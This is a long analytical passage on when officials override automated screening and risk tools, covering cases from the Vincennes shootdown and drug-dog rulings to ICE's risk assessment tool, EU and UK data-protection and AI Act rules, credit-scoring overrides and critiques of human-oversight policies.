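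Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. An unreviewed alert was therefore weak evidence of a gun. The 1% figure does not show how often staff missed a cancellation, because an alert that is cancelled and then ignored rarely leads to an investigation.

### A climbing airliner

The US Navy warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A crew member reported a radio identification signal associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings. Over the next few minutes, the captain heard reports that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

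The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with data tapes from the ship's radar system. The tapes showed that the airliner had climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it. They also showed a civilian identification signal. The investigators thought the crew member who reported a descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

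The radar system did not classify the aircraft as safe, so the crew did not strictly override a passing result. They rejected correct measurements, or failed to take them in, because they already believed, from an earlier and weaker signal, that they were under attack. A judge who forms a suspicion before reading a file could make the same mistake without noticing. The tapes make the case unusually informative. From the testimony alone, investigators might have concluded that the aircraft had descended.

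The captain had only minutes to decide and believed his crew's lives were at stake. He had reason to think M in the override rule was enormous, so even modest odds of an attack could have seemed to justify firing. But W was enormous too, because mistakenly firing on a civilian aircraft would kill everyone aboard.

### A match that contradicted the description

Police can make the opposite mistake by acting on a flag despite evidence against it. In August 2025, *The New York Times* reported the arrest of Trevis Williams, whom New York City police had identified with facial recognition. A woman had reported that a delivery man exposed himself to her and described him as about five feet six inches tall. Police ran an image from security video through the software, and the possible matches included Williams, who is six feet two.

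Detectives put his photograph in a line-up, and the woman picked him out. Police arrested him in April 2025 and held him for more than two days. His phone's location data indicated that he had been miles away at the time, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

The woman's identification was not independent of the facial recognition match it seemed to confirm. The software searches for people who look like the person in the video, so a witness is more likely to wrongly identify an innocent man it selects than one chosen at random. Treating the line-up as independent evidence counts the same resemblance twice. The eight-inch height difference came from a separate source, and checking it required no special skill.

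### A nervous driver at the border

Ignoring a passing screening result can also prevent a disaster. On 14 December 1999, Ahmed Ressam drove a rental car onto a ferry from Victoria, Canada, to Port Angeles, Washington, carrying a Canadian passport in a false name. US immigration officers in Victoria had checked that name against their records, found nothing against him and let him board.

At Port Angeles, customs officers noticed that Ressam was nervous and sent him for a closer inspection. He tried to run away. Inspectors found bomb-making materials in the well under the spare tyre, according to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. Ressam had planned to attack Los Angeles International Airport.

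Nervousness is a weak signal, but so was the clear search result. A search for a false name is unlikely to find anything, whether the traveller is a terrorist or a tourist, so the result barely changed the odds that this traveller was a threat. The officers also chose a mild response. Inspecting a car more closely delays an innocent driver, whereas the suspicion at Kenwood ended with a teenager held at gunpoint.

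The case became famous because there was a bomb in the car. To learn how reliable a sign nervousness is, someone would have to count the nervous drivers whose cars contained nothing and search a sample of the calm ones.

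## How courts treat action taken after a passing check

US customs officers can search a car at the border without suspicion, so the search that caught Ahmed Ressam would have been lawful even if he had seemed calm. Away from the border, police need grounds for suspicion, and someone who passes a check can argue that the pass removed those grounds. Reasonable suspicion, which allows a brief stop to investigate, requires specific facts suggesting that a crime has happened or is about to happen. Probable cause, which allows an arrest or the search of a car, requires a fair probability that the person has committed an offence or that a search will find evidence of one.

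Many of the American rulings on this question concern drug-sniffing dogs and breath tests. They apply to risk scores only by analogy, because a dog is not an automated tool and a breath test measures a person's current state instead of predicting behaviour. The situations are similar in that a check finds nothing and an official acts anyway on other signs.

### A dog that did not alert

In *United States v. Davis* (2005), Judges Moore and Sutton disagreed about how much a drug dog's failure to alert should count against other evidence. Investigators in Illinois suspected Keith Presley of supplying cocaine. Three times they had stopped people who had just met him, four people in all, and each time they found large amounts of the drug. On 29 April 1999 they watched him talk in a driveway to Kevin Davis, whom they did not know. Two large detergent boxes stood near Davis's Range Rover, and investigators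 had earlier found similar boxes in a building where they believed Presley's group repackaged drugs.

An Indiana state trooper stopped Davis for speeding at about 6:45 p.m. Davis refused a search and asked to leave, but the trooper said the car had to stay until a dog arrived. The dog, Rocky, showed some interest in the rear of the car but did not alert. Police kept the car there until a second dog arrived at about 8:20 and alerted. They then got a search warrant without telling the magistrate about Rocky and found $705,880 in cash.

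Moore, writing for the majority of the Sixth Circuit appeals court, held that the police lost reasonable suspicion when Rocky failed to alert. Keeping the car for most of another hour therefore violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The warrant did not cure the violation, because the facts fell short of probable cause once the second dog's alert was excluded and Rocky's failure to alert was included. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether Davis's conviction could stand.

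Moore objected that police who hold someone on reasonable suspicion do not get "unlimited bites at the apple". Statistics support the objection, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alert. If each dog wrongly alerted at 10% of clean cars, and the dogs' errors were independent, police who called up to three dogs would get at least one alert at 27% of clean cars. The pretrial officer who told Riley about trying different answers in borderline cases was repeating a check in a similar way.

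The majority also relied on an earlier case that involved an automated check. In *Bennett v. City of Eastpointe*, police suspected that two bicycles were stolen and ran the serial numbers through Michigan's police database. Nobody had reported the bicycles stolen, but the police took them anyway. The Sixth Circuit held that the seizure was unlawful because it no longer served any investigation. The court required more than the original suspicion after the search found nothing, even though some thefts go unreported and a clear search does not prove that a bicycle belongs to its rider.

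### When other evidence survives the pass

Sutton accepted that police with only reasonable suspicion may not bring in a second dog after the first fails to alert. He dissented because he thought that the meeting, the boxes and Presley's record had given the police probable cause from the start, and that a dog's failure to alert does not by itself eliminate it.

Many courts had said the same. In a 1982 ruling, Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, called a dog's failure to react "just another element to be considered". Other judges pointed out that couriers mask the smell of drugs, or that handlers do not train dogs to find certain drugs because they could harm the dogs. Moore replied that the police in those cases had probable cause without a dog's help, but here had only reasonable suspicion.

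Bayes' rule gives some support to treating the two standards differently. Suppose a dog alerts at 90% of cars containing drugs and stays silent at 90% of cars without them. Its silence divides the odds of drugs by nine, so a 25% chance of finding drugs falls to less than 4%, and a 75% chance falls to 25%. Courts do not attach percentages to either standard, but a pass leaves more suspicion when there was more to begin with. The calculation also counts against Sutton, because a fall from 75% to 25% could reduce probable cause to something weaker.

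His better argument was that Rocky had tested for the wrong thing. After a drug sale, the seller drives away with money, and a drug dog may not react to cash. The police did find cash in the search, but they cannot use what a search finds to justify it.

Sutton also argued that if a failed check could take away an officer's power to search, officers who already had probable cause would skip the check. Officials might likewise avoid a screening tool if its passes bound them. That risk is greatest where using the tool is optional, and lower in New Jersey, where judges receive a PSA result whether or not they want one.

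In a more recent Sixth Circuit case, *United States v. Peake-Wright*, the court upheld a search made after a drug dog did not alert, because the suspicious signs had not pointed specifically to drugs (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2025). Peake-Wright was a passenger in a car whose driver had a suspended licence. He behaved strangely, took off his jacket in bitterly cold weather and seemed to distance himself from it. The officers, who also knew that he had a history involving firearms, searched the jacket and found a pistol. Similarly, a judge who fears violence can reasonably give little weight to New York's Release Assessment, which predicts only court attendance, although the judge still needs good evidence of violence.

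### Drivers who pass a breath test

Courts treat a breath test taken before an arrest differently from one taken after it. Police in Newton, Iowa, gave Tayvin Galanakis roadside sobriety tests. He took too many steps in one and did not count aloud in another, but otherwise did well. A breath test then found no alcohol. The officers asked him to take a drug test at the station, and when he changed his mind and asked to go home, they arrested him. The drug test was also negative.

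Galanakis sued, and the officers claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The Eighth Circuit denied them immunity in an opinion by Judge Kelly (2025), holding that no reasonable officer could have seen a substantial chance that Galanakis was intoxicated. The officers had to weigh everything they knew, including the signs of sobriety, and could not rely only on a few awkward moments. A jury has since awarded him $105,000 (Kauffman, 2026, *Traffic stop results in a $105,000 judgment against City of Newton*).

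A breath test cannot detect drugs, so the officers could have been right to keep investigating if they had seen strong signs of drug use. But little else pointed to intoxication once the test had ruled out alcohol.

A negative test after an arrest is weaker evidence that the arrest was unlawful, because courts judge probable cause by what the officer knew at the time. In the U.S. District Court's *Ebner v Cobb Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2020), a Georgia case, the drivers' own expert agreed that an officer can have probable cause despite the result of a later test. But a later test can affect whether police may keep holding someone.

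Seana Barnett's case depended on that second question. A sheriff's deputy in Seminole County, Florida, arrested her in March 2014 on suspicion of drink-driving. Two breath tests at the jail gave readings of 0.000, and there was no evidence of any other drug, according to *Seana Barnett v. Sara MacArthur* (Jordan, 2020). The deputy responded by ordering a urine test for drugs and citing her for driving under the influence, according to an earlier ruling (Eleventh Circuit, 2017). The jail then kept Barnett for eight hours, even after she posted bond, because the sheriff's policy was to hold everyone arrested for drink-driving that long.

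A policy like this overrides every pass without anyone considering the person who passed. The Eleventh Circuit revived Barnett's claim against the sheriff over her detention, according to Justia's *Barnett v. MacArthur* (2020). A district judge later permanently blocked the policy, and the sheriff appealed. The judge found that the policy applied "without exception", even when a breath test had left no probable cause to continue the detention, according to Courthouse News.

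Qualified immunity makes some of these rulings a poor guide to what the Constitution permits. In 2011 the Eleventh Circuit ruled for two Florida deputies whom Roger Festa had sued over his arrest and jailing for drink-driving. The court said they had no "fair warning" that continuing to detain him was unconstitutional, according to The Truth About Cars' *Federal Court Upholds DUI Jailing of Sober Man* (2011). Officials can win on this ground even if the detention was unconstitutional, so counting their victories would overstate how often courts approve of action against people who passed a check.

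### Searches that need no suspicion

Airport screeners have much more freedom than roadside police. Daniel Aukai walked through a metal detector at Honolulu airport in February 2003 without setting it off, and his belongings passed the X-ray. But he had not shown identification at check-in, so an airline agent had written "No ID" on his boarding pass. The Transportation Security Administration sent all such passengers for a second screening, even those who had passed the first.

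An officer passed a handheld detector over Aukai, and it sounded repeatedly at one trouser pocket. Aukai said the pocket had nothing in it and that he no longer wanted to fly. A supervisor made him empty the pocket, which held a methamphetamine pipe, and police then found bags of the drug on him. He was sentenced to 70 months in prison.

In *United States v. Aukai* (2007), Judge Bea's opinion for the Ninth Circuit upheld the search, treating airport screening as an administrative search, which serves a regulatory purpose and requires neither suspicion nor consent. Aukai had submitted to the whole process by walking through the detector and could not end it by deciding not to fly. Bea argued that otherwise terrorists could probe airport security repeatedly and leave whenever they were about to be caught. Judge Graber and two colleagues agreed that the search was lawful but thought the references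 to terrorism unnecessary, since the search would have been just as reasonable in 1997.

Under the 2007 opinion in *United States v. Aukai*, officers needed no grounds for a second search, so a silent detector did not rule one out. Judge Bea's 2006 opinion in the same case had reached the same result more awkwardly by calling the silent first screening "inconclusive", a label the 2007 reasoning made unnecessary.

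The court did not ask whether passengers without identification are more likely to carry weapons. It could overlook how weak a signal missing identification might be because the intrusion was small. The search took no more than 18 minutes, and officers made it more intrusive only after the handheld detector sounded. Bea also required screeners to search no more intensively than needed to find weapons or explosives, and to act in good faith for that purpose.

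The Ninth Circuit had already gone further in *United States v. Marquez* (2005), in which screeners had randomly selected a passenger for a check with a handheld detector in addition to the ordinary one. The National Academies list the case among those upholding random selection. Random selection has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence against the person selected. A random second check can still be worthwhile, because it may catch things the first detector missed and smugglers cannot predict it. Random selection also gives officers no chance to act on prejudice.

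### What a sentencing judge may do with a score

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerns a defendant who was flagged as high-risk. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered his ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool. The company that made COMPAS kept the formula secret, so Loomis could not check how it had produced his ratings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other reasons for it.

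The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when deciding whether to divert a low-risk person from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose on probation. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. A judge who considers a score must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

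Under these rules, a judge may count a low score as a reason to keep someone out of prison, but may not imprison anyone because of a high score. *Loomis* does not require judges to follow a low score, and the court expected them to use their own discretion in every case. A Wisconsin judge can therefore imprison someone whom COMPAS rates low-risk without showing that the rating is wrong, as long as the judge has proper grounds for the sentence.

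New Jersey requires judges to explain departures from the PSA, which should discourage overrides. A Wisconsin judge who uses COMPAS must show that the sentence does not depend on it. This should discourage judges from deferring to the tool, although they can satisfy the rule by listing familiar facts such as the seriousness of the offence.

### ICE's low-risk detainees

Litigation over ICE's Risk Classification Assessment deals more directly with people who passed. ICE officers must decide within 48 hours whether to detain or release someone, and a person they detain may wait weeks or months to see an immigration judge. In 2017, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, and the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) wanted to know how officers were deciding after that change. One of its lawyers asked for each person's scores, the tool's recommendation, and whether the officer and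 supervisor had agreed with it (Austin, 2018, *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*). The NYCLU then sued for the records.

Austin's request cited a Reuters report that the number of people without criminal records whom ICE booked into detention had tripled in 2017, to more than 43,000. That figure could reflect more arrests as well as fewer releases. The records the NYCLU obtained were more informative because they covered people with the same risk rating. From 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low-risk, compared with about 3% over roughly the next two years.

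The NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a group of public defenders, used these figures in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action against the New York office. They argued that the office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required officers to consider each person individually. In 2020, federal judge Alvin Hellerstein found that their case was likely to succeed and ordered the office to stop applying such a policy while the case continued.

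Under the ruling, officers could still detain people with low scores after considering each case, so a low score did not create a right to release. A single detention would have been weak evidence that officers were not exercising judgement, since the officer might have had private information about that person. But officers were much less likely to have suddenly acquired such information about nearly everyone the tool rated low-risk. The figures could therefore support a finding that officers were not exercising judgement, even though nobody had established how accurate the ratings were.

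A later Illinois case, *Castañon Nava v. Department of Homeland Security*, allows a comparison between the tool's ratings and ICE's own. It is a class action about immigration arrests without warrants. In November 2025 Judge Jeffrey Cummings ordered the government to specify which of 614 people would pose a "high public safety risk" if released. The next day the government submitted a list in *Defendants' Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (MacKenzie, 2025). The list named 16 such people and included any ratings the tool had given to everyone on it.

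| Tool's rating for risk to public safety | People ICE designated high-risk |
|---|---|
| High | 1 |
| Medium | 11 |
| Low | 4 |

So ICE rated 15 of the 16 as more dangerous than the tool had. It also left out more than 30 people whom the tool had rated high, so the two methods identified almost entirely different people as dangerous.

ICE may have had good reasons for some of these differences. Its explanations mostly cite arrests or convictions, such as for assault or domestic violence. Officers could have learned about these after the tool produced its rating, or considered them more serious than the rating implied. Other explanations are too brief to assess. For two of the four people with low ratings, the only explanation is "foreign criminal" or "national security". ICE gave no reasons for leaving out the people whom the tool had rated high.

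A low rating for public safety was also only a partial pass, because officers may detain someone for either danger or risk of flight. The tool rated most people on the list low for danger but high for risk of flight, and a flight rating that is high for nearly everyone does little to distinguish between them. The list doesn't show what the tool recommended, because the column headed "RCA Final Decision" mostly contains levels such as "Low" and "Medium / High".

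Cummings planned to release people on the list who were not high-risk while the court examined their arrests. The Seventh Circuit suspended those releases in November 2025 and kept them on hold in December while it considered the government's appeal. The dispute was about whether the arrests were lawful and what the judge could order, so neither court had to decide whether ICE or its tool assessed danger more accurately.

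### Scores and matches in European law

European courts have instead asked when a human decision is really the tool's. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay debts. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had the final say.

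The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in its *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

How often officials override a tool can therefore affect whether the tool's maker has legal duties. If lenders refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, the score itself counts as the decision. A lender who refuses someone despite a good score has not drawn strongly on it, so the applicant would have to challenge the lender's own reasons. Cases between these two are harder, and the court did not set a percentage for deciding them. The professionals tested by Gaudeul and colleagues fall in this middle group because the tool influenced their choices even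 though they often rejected its advice.

*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which the same court decided in June 2022, concerned the automated screening of air passengers. EU countries compare booking records with police databases and with preset criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. The court required an official to review each match before anyone acts on it against the passenger. Countries must give these officials clear, objective criteria, and the authorities must prefer the human review to the automated match where the two conflict.

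The judges had figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found at least five out of six automated matches to be wrong. A match is therefore weak evidence, and the review protects people mainly by letting reviewers override matches in the passenger's favor. The court did not require a similar review of passengers who produced no match, and its ruling gives little guidance on an officer who stops such a passenger on a hunch.

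### How judges handle accuracy

Courts seldom have figures like the five in six, and they usually look mainly at what else the official knew, such as Peake-Wright's jacket or Galanakis's footwork. The court in *Loomis* required reports containing COMPAS scores to include a warning to judges about the tool's limits, including that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. A judge cannot work out from such a warning how far to trust a particular low score.

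*Davis* is a partial exception, because Moore relied on evidence that Rocky's success rate at identifying drugs was over 90%. The opinion does not specify whether this means that Rocky alerted at over 90% of the cars that contained drugs or that over 90% of his alerts were correct. In the first case, his silence was strong evidence that a car had no drugs. In the second, the figure is almost no help in judging his silence, since a dog that alerted only at the most obvious cars could have the same success rate while missing most of the drugs.

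Sutton's evidence had a similar problem. To show that dogs are fallible, he cited court cases in which they had alerted falsely between 7% and 38% of the time, but the question in *Davis* was how far to trust a dog that did not alert.

There may be no figure for how often a detection dog is wrong when it doesn't alert. Police learn that an alert was wrong when they search the car and find nothing, but if the dog doesn't alert, they normally let the driver go without a search, so nobody learns whether the dog missed something.

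## Rules on who may override, and how

Courts review overrides after they have harmed someone, but statutes, regulations and agency manuals can control them in advance by setting who may reject a tool's output, whose approval that person needs and what they must record. Most recent rules aim to protect people from automated decisions. They permit overrides in general terms, and few distinguish between clearing someone the tool wrongly flagged and detaining someone it correctly cleared.

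### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

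The override power in Article 14 applies equally to passes and flags. The article sets no standard of evidence for an override and does not require a reason. An official may override a pass on a hunch, just as another may override a result after noticing that the tool has confused two people. Under the article, oversight should minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A needless detention infringes a right, so carelessly overriding a pass conflicts with that aim, but the aim does not impose any procedure.

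The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. If each reviewer misses half of all false matches, a quarter get past both when they judge independently, but half do when the second simply agrees with the first. The article sets no equivalent requirement for an officer who stops someone the system did not match.

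*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the duty on awareness for concentrating on suppliers and neglecting the design of the system and the conditions in which people use it. The paper also expects the duty to be hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that a manual mentions automation bias, but not whether an official had it in mind while reading a particular file. Article 14 also does not mention the opposite danger, that officials will trust their own hunches too much.

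Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but only for decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. Someone who was passed by the system but refused by a human might have to argue that the refusal was still based partly on the output.

None of these duties applies yet to the systems discussed here. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same new date.

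### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

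Article 22 can protect someone from an automated flag that nobody has checked, but it doesn't entitle them to a favourable decision because the system passed them. Once an official has genuinely considered a case and refused it, the decision is no longer solely automated. The person can still use other data protection rights, such as asking to see their data and having errors corrected.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations the following February. EDRi, a digital-rights network that had opposed weakening the article, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft dropped the proposal to do so. In June, the law firm Noerr reported in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that the Commission and the Council differed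 substantially and that there had been no decisive progress. The original wording therefore remained in force.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can add detail by regulation. The Act permits more automated decisions than Article 22 did, except those using sensitive data such as health records. People subject to a significant automated decision can still make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

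Override rates are poor evidence that human involvement is meaningful. Officials may accept nearly every recommendation because the tool is good or because they never read the file. An agency can also cite overrides as proof of staff involvement whether or not they were right, which gives it a reason to welcome bad ones.

### US federal guidance

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to federal agencies on "high-impact" AI (memorandum M-25-21). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Unlike Article 22, the guidance can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to add safeguards, including testing, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a tool that lacks these safeguards unless a senior official grants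 a waiver.

An agency cannot avoid these safeguards merely by having someone approve each result. But the memorandum excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules written by people. That might exclude ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, whose weights officials have repeatedly changed by hand, even though a simple points system can lead to detention just as a neural network can. The guidance also lets each agency decide when staff may reject a tool's advice and what evidence they need.

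### Written reasons in bail and credit

American bail laws deal more directly with overriding a pass. In New Jersey, a judge who sets release conditions contrary to the tool's recommendation must explain why in the release document, and a judge who detains someone must give written findings and reasons. This requirement helped Juan Molchor and Jose Rios. Their detention orders cited only immigration status, so the appeals court could see the judge's mistake. Reversing the orders would have been harder if they had also listed the other reasons the judge mentioned.

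Written reasons expose an error only when officials give their real reasons. After the New Jersey Supreme Court's ruling, for example, a judge who distrusts undocumented defendants knows not to give immigration status as the sole reason.

A 2011 Kentucky law requires courts to release, without money bail, defendants who pose a low risk and are likely to return. The judge must consider the tool's assessment, but the duty to release depends on what the judge finds. A judge who disagrees with a low-risk rating can therefore find that the defendant is not low-risk, and Albright noted that "flight risk" was enough of an explanation. That phrase repeats the legal test, so a reviewer cannot learn from it which fact worried the judge or whether the tool had already taken that fact into account.

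In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Its official commentary covers lenders that use both a credit score and human judgement. If an applicant passes the credit-scoring stage but an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons given must come from the employee's assessment, even if the score included the same facts. The applicant can then challenge any mistake in that assessment, such as a wrong belief about an old debt.

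### Refusals above the cut-off

Bank examiners call it a high-side override when a lender refuses an applicant whose credit score passes the cutoff, and a low-side override when it approves one whose score fails. Guidance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, divides overrides into three kinds. An informational override relies on facts the score did not use, a policy override applies a special rule to a type of application, and an intuitional override relies on an employee's judgement.

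These categories would have clarified much of the evidence on other tools, because a validation study can assess human intuition only after excluding policy overrides. Bhutta and colleagues studied 578,000 refused mortgages but could not tell which were refused because of failed income checks and which because of lenders' extra standards. Cohen and colleagues found that a single policy on sex offences dominated the results for federal probation.

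The high-side override rate also needs the right denominator, which is the number of applicants who pass. If 1,000 people apply for a loan, 800 pass and the bank refuses 40 of those, the rate is 5%, not 4%. A bank that raised its cut-off could report a lower rate while refusing more people, because some applicants it would previously have refused by override would no longer pass.

Examiners watch the override rate for two reasons. Frequent overrides in either direction suggest that the bank does not trust its model or that the model no longer fits its customers. They also leave room for discrimination. The fair-lending procedures that US regulators published in 2009 list high override rates, unclear guidance on exceptions and poor records of the reasons among the warning signs.

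Banks can check low-side overrides, where staff approve an applicant the score would reject, by seeing who repays. High-side overrides, where staff refuse an applicant the score would approve, leave no repayment record, and detention creates the same problem for bail research. Lenders can partly get around this because a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repay. This evidence is imperfect, since people who find another lender may be safer borrowers than those who do not, and the other loan may have different terms.

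### What the ICE audit examined

The history of ICE's tool shows how a duty to give reasons can shift from one decision to the opposite one. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022) describes how the Department of Homeland Security adopted the tool in 2012 to limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to abscond. The complaint summarised in *Velesaca v. Wolf* alleges that ICE removed the option of release on bond in 2015 and the separate release option in 2017. But an ICE spokesman said after the 2017 change that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*.

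In the early years, overrides in both directions required the same paperwork, but they were not equally common. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when officers and supervisors had to enter an explanation for any disagreement with the tool. Officers and supervisors disagreed more often with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones. Hausman found that before the 2017 change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release and almost no recommendations to detain.

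When ICE removed the tool's release option, the duty to explain shifted from staff who detained low-risk people to staff who released them, because releasing someone could now mean disagreeing with the tool. ICE also changed the tool to refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

The department's inspector general later audited ICE's use of the tool, in a report summarised by HSToday, a trade news site. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3.5%. Auditors examined 266 of those releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190, or 71%. If the sample was representative, about 8,400 of the 11,754 releases lacked sufficient justification.

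A poorly explained release may still be a good decision. The tool rated 11,608 of the people released as a high flight risk but only 328 as a high risk to public safety. The auditors were checking files, and the figures do not show how many of these people later absconded or committed a crime.

The auditors also checked whether officers had used the tool before detaining people. They found that ICE had not assessed 79,977 of the 244,376 people it detained in 2023. Some field offices assessed everyone, while Houston completed 31% of the required assessments, and officers there claimed that each office could "do things their way". The sample of justifications contained only releases, so the audit gives no equivalent figure for detentions.

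Auditors may have had few cases to sample in which ICE detained someone despite a release recommendation. ICE completed about 338,000 assessments of detained people over the two years, close to the number of detention recommendations. The tool therefore appears to have recommended detention for nearly everyone, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same people. Auditors could still have sampled detained people with low ratings for both danger and flight risk, and checked whether the files justified holding them.

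The inspector general recommended a formal policy on how officers should document their reasons, "especially when deviating" from the tool's recommendation. ICE agreed, and the inspector general has since closed the recommendation. The wording covers deviations toward detention or release, but no detention would count as a deviation if the tool never recommended release.

### The Home Office's case-prioritisation tool

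The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to select cases for immigration enforcement. Staff accept or reject each recommendation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on training materials that the campaign group obtained from the Home Office. It reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Both differences could nudge a busy caseworker towards accepting.

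The Home Office describes the tool's influence differently. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), an acceptance also has no effect until someone enters the action in a separate casework system, so acting on a recommendation takes some work too. The notice does not address the claim that only rejections need an explanation, and the form could still make rejecting slower even if staff are encouraged to reject.

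The two sides also disagree about what IPIC does. The Home Office says it is used to choose which case a caseworker should look at next, not to decide whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. Privacy International argues in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* that the recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal and denial of services. In August 2025 it complained to the ICO and asked the regulator to stop the Home Office using the tool. If the Home Office is right, accepting a recommendation has less serious consequences for the person, but a place near the front of an enforcement queue is still a disadvantage.

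IPIC's recommendations are flags, so caseworkers must explain only lenient overrides, in which they decline to pursue someone the tool flagged. In an adverse override, a caseworker would pursue someone the tool had not flagged. There would be no recommendation to reject, so nothing in the reported design would prompt an explanation. The same is true of any system that records only its flags.

The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Reviewers can accept or reject its recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or move the person to a device they carry, but Privacy International says they have no broader discretion. A reviewer who thinks someone needs no tracking may therefore have no way to record that view, which would make the power to override of little use in that case.

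### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these fail to do good and also do harm. He reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override a tool, and others required meaningful human involvement.

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell which is which. When lawmakers assume otherwise, he argues, the promise of human review makes a flawed tool seem safe to adopt. When the tool fails, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to catch the mistake instead of on the agency that bought the tool. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* makes a similar complaint: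 "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

The field evidence weakens Green's first step but does not refute it. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, and letting the Dane County judge depart from the PSA seems to have been worthwhile. People can therefore sometimes correct a tool. But the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied mostly did worse than their tool, so a legislature cannot assume which result it will get, and Green's demand for evidence in each setting still holds.

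Another reply is that humans are involved for reasons besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, 2023) describes other roles, such as taking responsibility for a decision or treating the person affected with dignity. A defendant may value being heard by a judge even if the judge predicts no better than a formula. That is a reason to hold a hearing, but it doesn't justify jailing someone afterward on a poor prediction.

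Green's proposal to require proof before adoption could also delay a tool that would improve on the judgement of unaided officials, which nobody had to validate. A limited trial like the one in Dane County would reduce this problem, since it collects the evidence while the tool is in use.

With adverse overrides, a tool can make human decisions look more objective than they are, a danger that Green's argument does not focus on. An agency can advertise a validated tool while its officials reject many of the tool's passes, as New York judges do in violent felony cases. Testing only the algorithm would miss this, so a review should also test the final decisions.

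### Asking for reasons in both directions

A simple reform would require the same explanation for rejecting a pass as for rejecting a flag. Neither the Home Office's reported design nor ICE's tool after 2017 meets this standard. But the first years of ICE's tool suggest that equal requirements may not be enough, because officials would still fear blame more for one kind of error than for the other.

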